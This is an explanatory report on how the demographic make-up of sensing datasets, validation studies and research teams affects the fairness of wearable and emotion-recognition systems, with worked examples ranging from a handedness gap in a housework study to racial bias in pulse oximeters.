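# Demographic Diversity in Sensing Datasets and Research Teams, and the Fairness of the Systems They Produce

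## How sensing datasets are made and what fairness means for them

A sensing system uses a device and a trained model to infer something about a person from signals such as motion, pulse, voice or video. Examples include a watch that estimates whether its wearer is walking or asleep, and software that infers emotion from a face on camera. Human activity recognition is the field of inferring what a person is doing (walking, sitting, eating) from sensor signals. Affective computing is research on systems that detect or respond to emotion. Most wrist heart-rate readings use photoplethysmography (PPG), which measures the pulse by shining light into the skin.

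The models in sensing systems learn from recordings of people, each labeled with what the person was doing or feeling. Researchers decide whom to record, where the sensor goes and who writes the labels. The resulting dataset's composition is the share of its participants in each demographic group. Team diversity usually means variation in gender, race, nationality or other characteristics among the people who build a dataset or system. Dataset composition and team diversity might each affect how well a system works for people who differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender, age, race or disability by which results may be compared.

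### One study from start to finish

For *HARMES* (2026), Burchard, Brückner and colleagues recorded twenty people doing housework with a sensor on each wrist, and trained models to tell fifteen activities apart, from brushing teeth to cutting vegetables. Their work follows the five-step routine in *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition Using Wearables* (Haresamudram, Tang and colleagues, 2024): collect signals, clean them, cut them into short windows, compute summary features of each window, and classify the window. Neural networks now do the last two steps together.

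One member of the team recruited all the participants. Volunteers had to be adults with no physical impairment that would affect the tasks. The team chose the activities partly with elderly care and assisted living in mind, so this rule excludes many of the people such a product would serve. The oldest participant was 67. In other respects the sample was broader than in many such studies, with ten women and ten men, a mean age of 38, and three left-handers (15 percent, which the team compared with the 9 to 18 percent in the world population). Other smartwatch researchers have recruited people close at hand. The ten people who tried out the system in *TransfHAR* (2026) came from "our university community" and averaged 26 years of age. The 38 in *SocialPulse* (2026) were students, staff and faculty of one American university, though its research team barred the laboratories' own assistants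 from taking part.

All twenty of the housework volunteers lived in Germany. Social scientists would call the sample WEIRD: Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, a term for samples drawn from a narrow part of humanity. Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *(Un)fair devices*, cite a 2010 study by Henrich and colleagues in which such populations made up 12 percent of the world's people and 96 percent of research samples. The term describes where people come from, so a sample can be WEIRD and perfectly balanced by gender, as this one is. (The team did not publish participants' education, so the E is a guess.)

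Each participant wore a smartwatch on the right wrist and a small motion and humidity sensor on the left, regardless of which hand they favoured. They did the chores at home, in random order and in their own way, while a researcher followed with a laptop and marked the start and end of each activity. Live labelling is precise, but *A Matter of Annotation* (2023) points out that people control their movements more when someone is watching. *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults* (2026) instead labels the older adults' activities by combining the output of a thigh sensor with the wearers' own spoken reports, which could give worse labels for anyone who reports less often.

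The team then cut the recordings into windows of five or ten seconds and trained a network to classify the activity in each. They trained on nineteen participants and tested on the twentieth, repeating this until each participant had been held out once. This prevents a model from scoring well by learning the habits of the person it is tested on. However, the recordings came from only eight homes, so at least thirteen participants were recorded in the same home as another participant, and the training data could include the same kettle and taps used in the test. The scores of the models that use sound are therefore probably slightly too high.

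With motion data from the right wrist alone, the model identified the correct activity in 60 percent of five-second windows on average. Burchard and colleagues also report results for each participant, which give the following averages by handedness.

| Signals the model used | 17 right-handers | 3 left-handers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wrist motion | 64% | 40% | 24 points |
| Left-wrist motion | 48% | 44% | 4 points |
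| Motion from both wrists | 66% | 52% | 14 points |
| Motion from both wrists, plus sound | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

On the right-wrist model, every left-hander scored below every right-hander, which cannot be inferred from the 60 percent figure. On the left-wrist model, left-handers did slightly worse than right-handers, even though they presumably do most of their work with that hand. If a busy wrist simply carried more information, they should have done better. A likely reason is that the model had learned what a left wrist does from people who mostly use it to hold things still. With only three people and a four-point difference, this is just a hint. The last row shows that a gap can shrink without adding participants, in this case by using sound, which does not depend much on which hand holds the sponge.

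In the same figures, more than half of the gap between women and men disappears when the left-handers are excluded. On the right-wrist model, the women averaged 66 percent and the men 55, in a sample with equal numbers of each. All three left-handers are men, and without them the men average 61 percent. A team that had recorded gender but not handedness could not have discovered this.

Publication is the team's last chance to decide what others can know about the data. This team put the data online under an open licence, with each participant's age, gender and handedness. Demographic reporting, meaning whether a paper states its participants' characteristics at all, varies between papers and is separate from whether the sample is balanced. *BenchHAR* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) pools fourteen public activity datasets and gives no gender breakdown for six of them. Either the original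 teams never published one or it was lost as the data was passed on.

### Why signals hide their subjects, and why the datasets are small

People looking through a collection of photographs can see roughly who is in it and notice if nearly all the faces are pale or young, but they cannot do this with motion traces, which look like a few wavy lines. Yfantidou and colleagues point out that skin tone is easy to see in a picture and much harder to infer from an oximeter's output. They add that a signal records only an effect. A rising heart rate may reflect alcohol or stress, and the trace alone is not enough to tell which. An outsider who suspects that a dataset leaves out a group, or that a model fails it, therefore usually has to rely on what the original team recorded about its participants. Signals can still contain demographic information that people cannot read, since models can predict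 demographic characteristics from heart-rate and step data. A model may therefore pick up on group differences that no human checker would spot.

Sensor data is hard to interpret by eye, which also keeps the datasets small. Computer vision researchers could pay crowds of strangers to label millions of images because anyone can tell a cat from a dog, but Haresamudram and colleagues note that even experts can fail to tell squats from walking in a motion signal. Someone therefore has to watch the person at the time, or film them and label the film later. This is slow and expensive and raises privacy problems, so public datasets often contain 10 to 20 people doing a handful of activities over a few hours. The housework study took 80 hours of recording, with one researcher supervising one participant at a time and nobody allowed to speak. Nine of the fourteen datasets that Cai and colleagues pooled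 have fifteen participants or fewer, and the largest has 90.

Some datasets are larger, such as *CAPTURE-24* (2024), which has 2,562 labelled hours from 151 people who wore a wrist tracker in daily life, and gives each person's age group and sex. The team recruited 166 people and dropped 15 for incomplete or poor data, so cleaning can also change who is in a dataset. Unlabelled data is much easier to get, because researchers can post watches to thousands of people. But a team that needs labels for a new device or activity generally collects its own data, and early in a project it tends to recruit within the university.

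Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in *A Framework for Designing Fair Ubiquitous Computing Systems* that these small datasets are also often private, which makes it hard for researchers to agree on common tests of fairness. Few researchers run such tests, according to Yfantidou and colleagues' review of papers in one of the field's leading journals.

### The subgroup gap, and what eleven people can show

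The simplest measure of unfairness is the subgroup gap, the difference in a system's error between two demographic groups. It suits the field because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, researchers mostly report accuracy and error rates. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) calls a gap of zero "equality of accuracy."

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines two fairness criteria that consider the kinds of error separately. Equalized odds requires a yes-or-no model to catch true cases and raise false alarms at the same rates in every group, while equal opportunity drops the condition on false alarms. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposes individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for any two people who are similar with respect to the task, and so depends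 on an agreed measure of similarity. The choice of definition matters because a fall detector that misses one fall in ten among men and five in ten among women can still have a subgroup gap of zero if it raises enough extra false alarms among men.

Suppose a team tests a system the same number of times on each of 100 people, 89 from group A and 11 from group B. The system is right 95 percent of the time for group A and 75 percent of the time for group B, so its overall accuracy is 0.89 × 95 + 0.11 × 75 = 92.8 percent. A reader who sees only that number will think the system works well and will not learn that it fails five times as often for group B as for group A.

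The team should not be too quick to announce a 20-point gap either. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a proportion is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For group B this is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/11), or about 26 points either way, so the true figure could be anything from 49 percent upwards. For group A the margin is under 5 points. The same method puts the difference between the groups between 46 points in A's favour and 6 points in B's. The formula is crude at this size (its upper limit for group B is 101 percent), and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals, a common substitute that resamples the data, are also unreliable for very small groups. An exact test doesn't settle the question, because its result depends on one volunteer. If the system is right for 85 people in group A and 8 in group B, the gap passes the conventional 5 percent threshold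 (p ≈ 0.03), but if it is right for 9 in group B, the gap fails (p ≈ 0.13).

To bring the margin for group B down to 5 points, the team would need about 290 people from that group alone, more than three times the size of the largest of the fourteen pooled datasets. Medicine has the same difficulty despite its larger samples. In simulations for clinical risk models (not sensing systems), *KAISEN* (2026) estimates a 73 percent chance of detecting a 0.05 difference between groups with 8,000 patients in each, but the median subgroup in its benchmark had 308. Hardt and colleagues could set sampling error aside because they assumed groups large enough for accurate estimates, but sensing studies rarely have such groups. A finding of no significant difference is weak reassurance when the group of concern has only eleven people. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting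 the size of each subgroup and the smallest gap the test could have detected, and treating a group too small to test as unresolved.

A sample can look larger than it is when each person contributes thousands of windows. The three left-handers in the housework study supplied about 6,600 five-second windows in total, and a formula that treated these as independent would give a margin of error of about one point, which is too narrow for a sample of three people.

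Even so, three people can sometimes be enough to show that a gap exists. If handedness made no difference, the chance that the three left-handers would have the three lowest scores out of twenty on the right-wrist model would be 1 in 1,140. The gap was large, appeared in all three, and has an obvious mechanism. But three people are too few to estimate its size reliably, especially as all three were men under 30.

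### From team to dataset to performance

The claim that diverse teams make fairer sensing systems has at least two links. The make-up of the team has to affect the make-up of the dataset, and the make-up of the dataset has to affect how well the system works for different groups. Each link needs its own evidence. For example, women researchers may recruit more women without this changing the model's errors, or balanced data may close gaps between groups even though the teams that collect it are no more diverse than others. A team can also affect performance without changing who is in the data, through its choice of which wrist participants wear the watch on or whether to break results down by person.

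The housework study cannot test the first link because it has only one dataset from one team. It is relevant to the second link, and the explanation that best fits its results is the usual one, an unbalanced sample of seventeen right-handers and three left-handers. Where the sample is the cause, recruiting more people from the underrepresented group should help.

A gap can also arise because a sensor works differently on different bodies. The best-known example is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin and is less accurate on dark skin. Yfantidou and colleagues describe a necklace for detecting eating that performs differently on people with a high body mass index, partly because it sits at a different distance from the neck. Adding participants helps only if the signal still contains the information the model needs. Otherwise, the hardware has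 to change.

Labels are the remaining possible source of unfairness. Research teams often label their own recordings, and if an annotator misreads how an older person gets out of a chair, the model will learn the mistake. This kind of error is the hardest to catch because teams usually test the model on the same labels, so it scores well for agreeing with the mistake. Recruiting more older people will not reveal the problem as long as the same annotators label their recordings in the same way.

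## Counts of who is in activity and emotion datasets

The fullest count of whom sensing researchers record, based on their published papers, covers the *Proceedings of the ACM on Interactive, Mobile, Wearable and Ubiquitous Technologies* (IMWUT), a leading journal for research on phones and wearables. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the papers IMWUT published from 2018 to 2022. Its 2026 revision, *(Un)fair devices*, extends the review to 2025.

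### The journal review and its 5 percent

Yfantidou and colleagues searched for papers with a word such as "wearable" or "smartphone" in the title, abstract or keywords. The text also had to contain a machine-learning term and a fairness term, such as "bias", "parity" or "equal". They read the results and kept only the papers that measured whether a system's performance differed by age, gender, race or a similar attribute.

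For 2018–2022 the search returned 523 papers, a little over half of those the journal published, and 49 qualified. Of the 474 excluded papers, 394 compared no groups and 42 used "bias" in an unrelated sense, such as the bias–variance trade-off in statistics. For 2018–2025 the team screened 957 papers and kept 89. In both periods, the papers that qualified were about 5 percent of all those the journal published.

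Because word searches miss things, the team checked theirs by reading all 56 papers in one recent issue. Seven qualified, and the search had found all of them. But seven is a small sample, and a search that found only two-thirds of qualifying papers would still find all seven about one time in 17. The true share could therefore be nearer 8 percent than 5, which would still mean that researchers seldom check.

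The 5 percent includes only papers that compared groups. A paper that described its participants as twelve women and eight men but gave one accuracy figure for all twenty is in the other 95 percent.

In the revision, women are 31 percent of participants and the mean age is 34. About one paper in ten reports participants' race, and in those papers 89 percent of participants are White. The revision does not make clear whether these figures describe the whole journal or only the 89 papers, but the 2023 version states that they describe only the papers that qualified.

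This matters because the review selected those papers for comparing groups. A team must record participants' gender to compare women with men, which helps explain why 42 of the original 49 papers stated it. Nobody has counted how often the journal's other papers do. They probably state it less often, and their samples may well be more lopsided, since a team that plans to compare groups has a reason to recruit enough people in each. The review's figures are best read as describing the journal's most careful authors.

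The same research group has looked at neighbouring outlets, including the MobiCom, MobiSys and SenSys conferences. For *The State of Algorithmic Fairness in Mobile Human-Computer Interaction* (Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023), it ran the same search on MobileHCI, a conference on how people use mobile devices. It screened 90 papers from 2017 to 2022 and kept 14, again about 5 percent of the total (261 papers). This figure is not quite comparable with the earlier 5 percent, because half of the 14 papers explored differences between groups without necessarily using machine learning. Their data also came mostly from usage logs and questionnaires, so many of them do not concern sensing systems.

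| What authors stated | IMWUT, 2018–2022 (49 papers) | MobileHCI, 2017–2022 (14 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 42 papers; on average 71 women among 136 people | 13 papers; medians of 46 women and 96 people |
| Age | 20 papers; mean age 31 | 10 papers; mean age 33.5 |
| Education | 10 papers; 92 of 144 college-educated | 10 papers; 92 of 144 highly educated |
| Employment | 7 papers; 152 of 208 employed | 2 papers |
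| Race | 6 papers; 88 of 112 White | No papers |
| Country | 36 of 42 papers had US participants | 5 of 14 papers had US participants |

Some of these numbers are unreliable. The two reviews give identical education figures, which can hardly be a coincidence, so one presumably contains a copying error. The journal review also gives the college-educated share as 80 percent, but 92 out of 144 is 64 percent. The count of 36 papers with US participants is too high by at least one, because only 32 of the 49 papers had an author based in the US and only three recruited anyone outside their authors' own countries. These errors don't change the general picture of young, educated participants, many of them American, but the individual percentages are too unreliable to quote exactly.

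The two reviews have the least data on race. In the journal, six papers stated participants' race and only two compared results by race, both of which found a gap. One team developing a detector for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, could not test whether skin tone mattered because 88.7 percent of their participants were White. None of the fourteen MobileHCI papers gave participants' race. Yfantidou and colleagues conclude from this that non-White people are underrepresented there, which may be true but cannot be established from papers that don't report race.

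### Why the share of women fell from 52 percent to 31

In the 2023 version of the journal review, the samples looked balanced, with an average of 136 people, 71 of them women. In the revision, the average sample has 395 people, 124 of them women. The average number of women rose by 53 and the average number of men by 206.

The most likely explanation is a few very large studies. If the revision kept the original papers, the added papers must average more than 600 participants each, and only about 27 percent of those participants were women. The 31 percent is calculated across all participants, so a study with 4,000 volunteers counts as much as 200 studies with 20 volunteers each. The average study could still be close to balanced.

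For someone who pools data from many studies to train one model, the make-up of the whole pool of participants matters. But most teams in this field train a model on their own volunteers, so the make-up of the typical study matters more to them. A median share of women per paper would describe the typical study better than either published figure.

All the papers in the review compared groups. For age, 15 papers reported a gap and 6 reported none. The counts were 13 and 9 for gender, and 9 and 4 for body measurements such as height and weight. These counts mix very different standards of evidence. More than a quarter of the papers used no significance test, none used a formal fairness measure, and there is no agreed size at which a difference becomes a gap. The counts also miss any comparison that found no gap and was left out of the paper.

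The review also reports that four in ten laboratory studies found no gap, compared with about one in twenty studies that followed people in daily life. Yfantidou and colleagues take this as a sign that controlled conditions hide gaps, which is plausible because everyone in a laboratory does the same movements in the same place with a correctly fitted sensor. Another possible explanation is that the daily-life studies had more participants and so a better chance of detecting a difference.

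Only five of the 49 papers are about activity recognition and another five are about behaviour and emotion, so the datasets are a better guide for those two fields.

### Public activity datasets

Researchers reuse the same few public activity datasets for years, so the people in them affect far more models than the participants in any single paper do. PAMAP2, which Reiss and Stricker released in 2012, contains data from nine people who wore motion sensors and a heart-rate monitor. Eight were men, and the average age was 27. UCI HAR, which most newcomers start with, has 30 volunteers aged 19 to 48 who carried a smartphone at the waist, and its documentation gives no breakdown by gender. USC-HAD is balanced by gender, with seven women and seven men, but its oldest participant was 49.

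These three datasets are typical in size and participants' age, and missing gender records are also common, as the collection that Cai and colleagues pooled showed. Gender balance varies a lot between datasets, as one would expect when a team recruits a dozen people from those around it. Age varies much less, since nearly everyone is a working-age adult and very few are over 65.

The age problem is at its most awkward in fall detection, where the intended users are old. Datasets for it usually consist of younger people pretending to fall, as Yfantidou and colleagues note. There is a decent reason for this, since no ethics board would let a team push 80-year-olds over. But a young volunteer who drops onto a mat on cue probably doesn't move like an older person who trips on a rug. (Whether activity models do in fact work worse for older adults is a matter for experiments.)

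In *Smartphone Sensing for the Well-being of Young Adults*, Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez (2020) found that none of the earlier smartphone sensing surveys they examined looked at participants' age, gender or country. They reviewed 26 studies themselves, but only included studies with young adults in the sample, so their review cannot show that the field leans young. Some of the 26 studies recruited young adults without specifying a target group, and readers could easily take the results to apply to everyone.

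### Volunteers who bring their own device

Recruiting a dozen people and handing each a sensor is slow, so researchers can instead ask people who already own a watch or phone to share its data, a design called bring your own device. This can reach thousands of people at little cost, but it limits the sample to people who bought the device. Cho, Yi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Demographic Imbalances Resulting From the Bring-Your-Own-Device Study Design* that these people tend to be younger, healthier and better educated than average.

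Cho and colleagues collected 15 such studies. Four did not report race or ethnicity, and none of the other eleven had participants who matched the racial and ethnic makeup of the US population. The researchers note that they did not search systematically and may have missed studies with more representative participants. Matching the US population is also a demanding test, which a study can fail by a little or by a lot.

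All of Us, a large health research programme run by the US National Institutes of Health, made a deliberate effort to recruit broadly, and more than 80 percent of its participants come from groups that medical research has historically underrepresented. The participants who owned a Fitbit and agreed to share its data were much less diverse: 70 percent were White and non-Hispanic, 4 percent were Black and 3 percent were Asian. The contrast is a little smaller than these figures suggest, because the programme's definition of an underrepresented group covers more than race.

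Cho and colleagues had the same trouble with their own study, CovIdentify, which began in April 2020 and aimed to detect COVID-19 from watch data. The Black and Latinx communities hit hardest by the pandemic were also the least represented among the volunteers. Between June and October 2020, the team tried to correct this in Durham, North Carolina, by giving talks to community groups, recruiting a liaison to the Latinx community, translating the website into four more languages, and handing out watches. Handing out watches works against the purpose of the design, which is to spare researchers from buying them, and the team notes that money for this is hard to find.

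The best public record of how such a pool changes over time is My Heart Counts, a heart-health study that Stanford University runs through an iPhone app. Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMHC*, released data from 11,894 of its participants. Where sex is known, 77 percent are men. The median age is 39. The figure for men conceals a large shift, which appears when the participants are grouped by the year of their first survey. (The numbers of women below are calculated from the percentages.)

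| Year of first survey | People whose sex is known | Men | Number of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,873 | 84.9% | 736 |
| 2016 | 2,015 | 73.9% | 526 |
| 2017 | 1,189 | 78.8% | 252 |
| 2018 | 1,229 | 65.0% | 430 |
| 2019 | 534 | 66.9% | 177 |
| 2020 | 464 | 62.9% | 172 |
| 2021 | 168 | 59.5% | 68 |
| 2022 | 135 | 58.5% | 56 |
| 2023 | 22 | 36.4% | 14 |

The number of women joining the study fell almost every year, but their share of new participants rose because the number of men fell faster. More than half of all the women in the dataset joined in 2015 and 2016. The launch year had the lowest share of women but brought in more of them than any other year. For training a model, 736 women out of 4,873 people are more useful than 56 out of 135.

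It is unclear why the launch drew so many men. The app came out in March 2015 as one of the first on Apple's new platform for medical research, and its early users may have been gadget enthusiasts more than heart patients.

The 11,894 people are also what remained of the more than 65,000 who signed up. About 52,000 completed enrolment, about 17,000 contributed data from their phone or watch, and about 12,000 of those agreed to let outside researchers use it. Each step could have changed the demographic mix.

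Those who remained also contributed unequally. Half gave less than about a week of data, while 13 percent gave a year or more. Schuetz and colleagues cite an analysis of eight remote studies, with nearly 110,000 participants, in which people from racial and ethnic minorities were more likely to be among the least engaged. They also describe Apple's Heart and Movement Study, which began 74 percent male and became more unbalanced as people dropped out in the first year. Because a model learns from the hours of recording, counting participants instead of hours can make its training data look more diverse than they are.

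*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a Google model trained on data from five million users of Fitbit and Pixel watches. Women make up a larger share of these users than of the US population. An earlier Google model, LSM-2, used data from about 60,000 people, of whom 62 percent were men, according to Schuetz and colleagues. The lean towards men in the earlier pools therefore depends on the brand, the year and which users the researchers select from the company's records.

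In a training set of five million people, a group that makes up 3 percent would still supply 150,000 people, nearly as many as the largest earlier training sets of wearable data had in total. The five million people have no health labels, however, so Narayanswamy and colleagues tested the model on 13,985 people from three studies who had known diagnoses or questionnaire scores. The same 3 percent would be about 420 people there, spread across 35 health questions, and not every participant answered all of them. People from small groups are therefore still scarce in the test data, though no longer in the training data. Narayanswamy and colleagues warn that the test participants are also Fitbit and Pixel users, and call for targeted recruitment and separate checks for subgroups.

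### Emotion datasets

Emotion is harder to record on demand than walking, so many affective computing datasets use actors who perform anger or joy, or internet photographs that someone has labelled with an emotion. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *Towards Affective Computing That Works for Everyone*, examined the field's datasets for race, sex or gender, age and mental health, and found a lack of diversity on all four. They argue that age and mental health matter because ageing changes how a face looks, and conditions such as depression can change how people speak and what their faces show.

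According to their descriptions, several well-known datasets cover a narrow range of people. JAFFE, a collection of posed faces from the 1990s, shows ten people, all Japanese women. The Cohn-Kanade collection drew on 210 adults in the United States aged 18 to 50, of whom 69 percent were women and 81 percent were of European descent. IEMOCAP, a voice dataset, is balanced by gender but has only ten actors, five men and five women. CREMA-D is more diverse, with 91 actors aged 20 to 74 from several ethnic groups.

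Datasets of body signals are closer to the activity datasets in size and participants' ages. DEAP contains brain waves and other signals recorded from 32 people watching music videos. Half were women, and the oldest was 37. For WESAD, which many researchers use to train stress detectors, 15 people wore sensors on the chest and wrist while they relaxed, watched funny clips or gave a speech. Three were women, and the average age was 27.5. The team excluded anyone with a mental disorder, which kept the measurements clean but left out the people who would probably benefit most from a stress detector. A larger sample recruited under the same rule would still leave them out.

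AffectNet contains about a million face images collected through search engines, and nobody asked the people in them for their age, gender or race. Anyone auditing a dataset like this has to guess these details from the images.

The Trace R&D Center's *Inclusive AI* (2022) summarizes a University of Maryland study of 190 datasets of audio, video, motion and other data collected from disabled people and older adults. The researchers found a good spread of ages overall, but large gaps in gender and in race and ethnicity. Some of the gender records were inferences made by watching the videos. Most datasets that recorded gender allowed only two answers, and the categories for race differed from country to country, so adding the datasets together does not give a meaningful total.

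The same study shows that a gap can begin before recruitment. Autism datasets contain few women and girls partly because the usual diagnostic criteria are more likely to identify autism in men and boys. Even a representative sample of diagnosed people would be mostly male.

### When the record is blank, and when the sample is lopsided

Only 3,769 of the 11,894 My Heart Counts participants reported their ethnicity, and 82 percent of those are White. The White share of the whole dataset could be anywhere from 26 percent, if nobody who left the question blank is White, to 94 percent, if all of them are. Neither extreme is likely, and the true share may be close to 82 percent, but that assumes people who skipped the question resemble those who answered it. Schuetz and colleagues decided not to break down their models' results by ethnicity because so few people had reported it.

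Better forms would help, but some demographic details are left out deliberately. To protect privacy, the Stanford team reduced skin type to three levels, merged racial and ethnic categories and removed postcodes before releasing the data. The Maryland researchers worry that people could use datasets from disabled participants to detect disabilities that users have not disclosed. Participants may therefore have good reasons not to state a condition, and an auditor who wants complete records is asking them to take a risk.

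Even a complete record of participants has to be compared with something, and the national population, the usual choice, is not always the right one. The data for a fall detector should match the people who might fall. A sample for testing fairness needs enough people in each group to detect differences in performance, which for small groups means recruiting far more than their share of the population. About 13 percent of Americans are Black, so a sample of 100 that mirrored the country would include around 13 Black participants, too few to detect anything but a very large gap.

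An unbalanced sample also does not, by itself, show that a system is unfair. Cho and colleagues argue that imbalance would do no harm if the illness showed up in the signal in the same way for everyone and the device worked equally well on everyone. They doubt that both conditions often hold, and they place the burden of proof on the researcher who wants to use an unbalanced sample. They also point out that to show a device works equally well for two groups, a team has to recruit plenty of people from both, and by then it has most of the balanced sample it was hoping to avoid.

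The My Heart Counts data are an example of how poorly a group's share of a dataset predicts how well models work for that group. Schuetz and colleagues trained a range of models on the same pool, which was three-quarters male, and scored each by how much it reduced error compared with a simple baseline. In filling in missing stretches of a recording, women had the lowest score of the four age and sex groups for 14 of the 15 methods. In predicting health and lifestyle from the recordings, several methods scored better for women. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, cut the error by 15 percent for women and 11 percent for men. The test included only 343 women, and the margins of error overlap. The baseline was also recalculated within each group, so a bigger improvement for women does not mean that their final error was smaller. But if a shortage of women in the data harmed every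 model in the same way, women should have scored worse in both tasks.

A balanced dataset can also produce unequal accuracy. The German housework dataset was balanced by gender, but its right-wrist model was still more accurate for women, a difference that a count by gender would not have revealed.

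## Validation studies of wearable health devices

The people in a training dataset shape what a model learns, and the usually smaller group in a validation study determines which of its mistakes researchers find. Participants in these studies wear a device while researchers take the same measurement with a trusted clinical method. Comparing the readings gives a measure of error, such as the average number of beats per minute by which a watch is wrong. The best reference for heart rate is an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. For blood oxygen, it is a blood sample from an artery.

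A validation study can find only the errors that happen to its participants. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes 42 earlier reviews of watches and fitness trackers. One of these reviews reports that the Fitbit One tracker counted zero steps for people walking at 0.3 to 0.5 metres per second. That is less than half a normal walking pace, and many frail older people walk no faster. A study of students walking on a treadmill at a normal pace would have correctly found that the tracker worked for them, but it would have missed this error.

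The choice of reference device also matters. Nelson, Low and colleagues (2020) point out in *Guidelines for wrist-worn consumer wearable assessment of heart rate in biobehavioral research* that some teams have tested watches against chest straps or pulse oximeters, which can differ from an ECG by up to 40 beats per minute. If the watch and the reference share a weakness, comparing them won't reveal it. For example, if a watch and a fingertip oximeter both read blood oxygen 3 percentage points too high on dark skin, the study will show perfect agreement.

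Independent studies are the only public check on the accuracy of many wearable features. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats heart-rate estimates on watches as a low-risk "wellness" feature and exempts them from premarket approval, according to *HEART-Watch* (Kaetheeswaran, Ma and colleagues, 2025).

### Who takes part in tests of optical sensors

Schipper, Oumar Djibrillah and colleagues (2026), in *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies*, collected 186 studies published from 2015 to 2025 that compared PPG readings from consumer wearables with reference measurements. The studies had 8,786 participants in total, with a median of 30 per study. Of the 186 studies, 160 tested pulse rate and 25 tested blood oxygen.

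The 179 studies that stated participants' sex had 8,203 participants in total, and on average 43 percent of a study's participants were women. The IMWUT review did not report an average across studies. More than half of the 179 studies had at least 40 percent of each sex, but 46 had mostly men, another 11 had only men, and three had only women.

Age is much less balanced. Among studies that did not exclude older adults, the median share of participants aged 65 or over was 0 percent. Across all studies with usable figures, older adults made up 20 percent of participants, or about 1,290 people. This share is higher because 97 percent of these older adults took part in studies of patients, which tended to be larger. The studies of healthy people included about 43 older adults in total over a decade of research.

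Few studies list every participant's age, so Schipper and colleagues estimated the share of participants over 65 from each study's mean and standard deviation, assuming that ages followed a normal distribution. For a study with a mean age of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, this gives about 0.02 percent, or effectively no one in a sample of 30. The researchers suspect that the method overstates the number of older participants.

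Older participants are concentrated in patient studies, which makes errors hard to explain. If a watch does worse on them, the cause could be stiffer arteries, heart disease or medication, and the studies include hardly any healthy 75-year-olds for comparison. The data on people with obesity have a similar problem. The median study had no participants with obesity, and about three-quarters of all participants with obesity were in patient studies.

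Part of the shortage is deliberate. Thirty-one studies admitted only younger adults, probably because many pulse-rate tests involve vigorous exercise, which can be dangerous for older people. A design choice can also exclude people by accident. In *Multi-site PPG* (Shao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), participants wore a sensor in an earring as well as on the finger, wrist and neck. They needed pierced ears, which partly explains why 19 of the 20 were women.

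No study excluded anyone because of skin tone, yet people with dark skin were the least represented group. Researchers usually record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts people into six types by how easily their skin burns and tans, from type I (always burns) to type VI (dark brown or black). Only 35 of the 186 studies reported skin tone. Nineteen gave enough detail to estimate the share of participants with each skin type, and in the median study among these, nobody had type V or type VI skin. Skin tone matters most in blood-oxygen studies, but only nine of the 25 reported it, though this was a higher proportion than among the other studies.

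Reporting has improved, from 1 of 24 studies in 2019 to 5 of 13 in the part of 2025 that the search covered. The make-up of the participants shows no clear trend. Study location probably affects who takes part, since 54 of the studies took place in the United States and none in an African country, although the search covered only papers in English. Schipper and colleagues also list the make-up of the research team as a possible barrier to taking part, but they did not compare teams, so their review offers no evidence on this.

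The gaps also appear in the reviews that doctors and policymakers are more likely to read. Of the 42 reviews that Kaplan and colleagues examined, 33 covered participants' age and 29 their gender, but only three (7 percent) covered race, partly because of omissions in the original studies. The figure for race is also out of date, because they searched for reviews in February 2023, before most of the recent rise in skin-tone reporting.

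In reviews that did compare groups, which group got more accurate readings could depend on what the watch was measuring. One review found heart rate readings more accurate in overweight people than in people of normal weight. Another found that the Apple Watch's estimates of energy burned had larger errors in people with a higher body mass index, and were too high for women and too low for men. Testing one feature on a varied group therefore does not show that the others work equally well.

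A diverse sample can still be too small to compare demographic groups. Kaetheeswaran and colleagues found that only four of twelve existing smartwatch datasets reported any details of race, so they recruited 40 adults aged 19 to 75 from eight racial groups. They say that this diversity enables fairness analyses. But the four largest groups account for 35 of the 40 people, leaving five people across the other four, too few for a comparison.

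### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger. Blood carrying oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than blood without it, so the ratio of red to infrared absorption indicates how much oxygen the blood holds. Skin and bone also absorb light, but by a steady amount, and the device uses only the part of the signal that varies with the pulse. In principle, melanin, the pigment in skin, should therefore not affect the reading.

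In practice, some of melanin's effect remains. One proposed explanation is that a red LED emits a narrow band of wavelengths instead of a single one. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths more strongly, so the light that reaches the blood is slightly redder than the device's formula assumes. Blood absorbs less of this redder light, so the formula gives a higher oxygen reading.

A pulse oximeter's formula comes from tests on healthy volunteers, who breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers draw blood from an artery. The manufacturer then fits a curve that links the light ratio to the blood results. If most of the volunteers have light skin, the curve is fitted mainly to light skin.

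A study of hospital records, published by Sjoding and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2020, brought the consequences of oximeter errors to wide attention. They compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of them, and counted how often the blood sample showed a dangerously low oxygen level, below 88 percent, when the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92 to 96 percent. At the University of Michigan, this happened in 88 of 749 pairs of readings from Black patients (11.7 percent) and 99 of 2,778 pairs from White patients (3.6 percent). In a larger group of intensive-care patients from other hospitals, the figures were 17.0 percent for Black patients and 6.2 percent for White patients.

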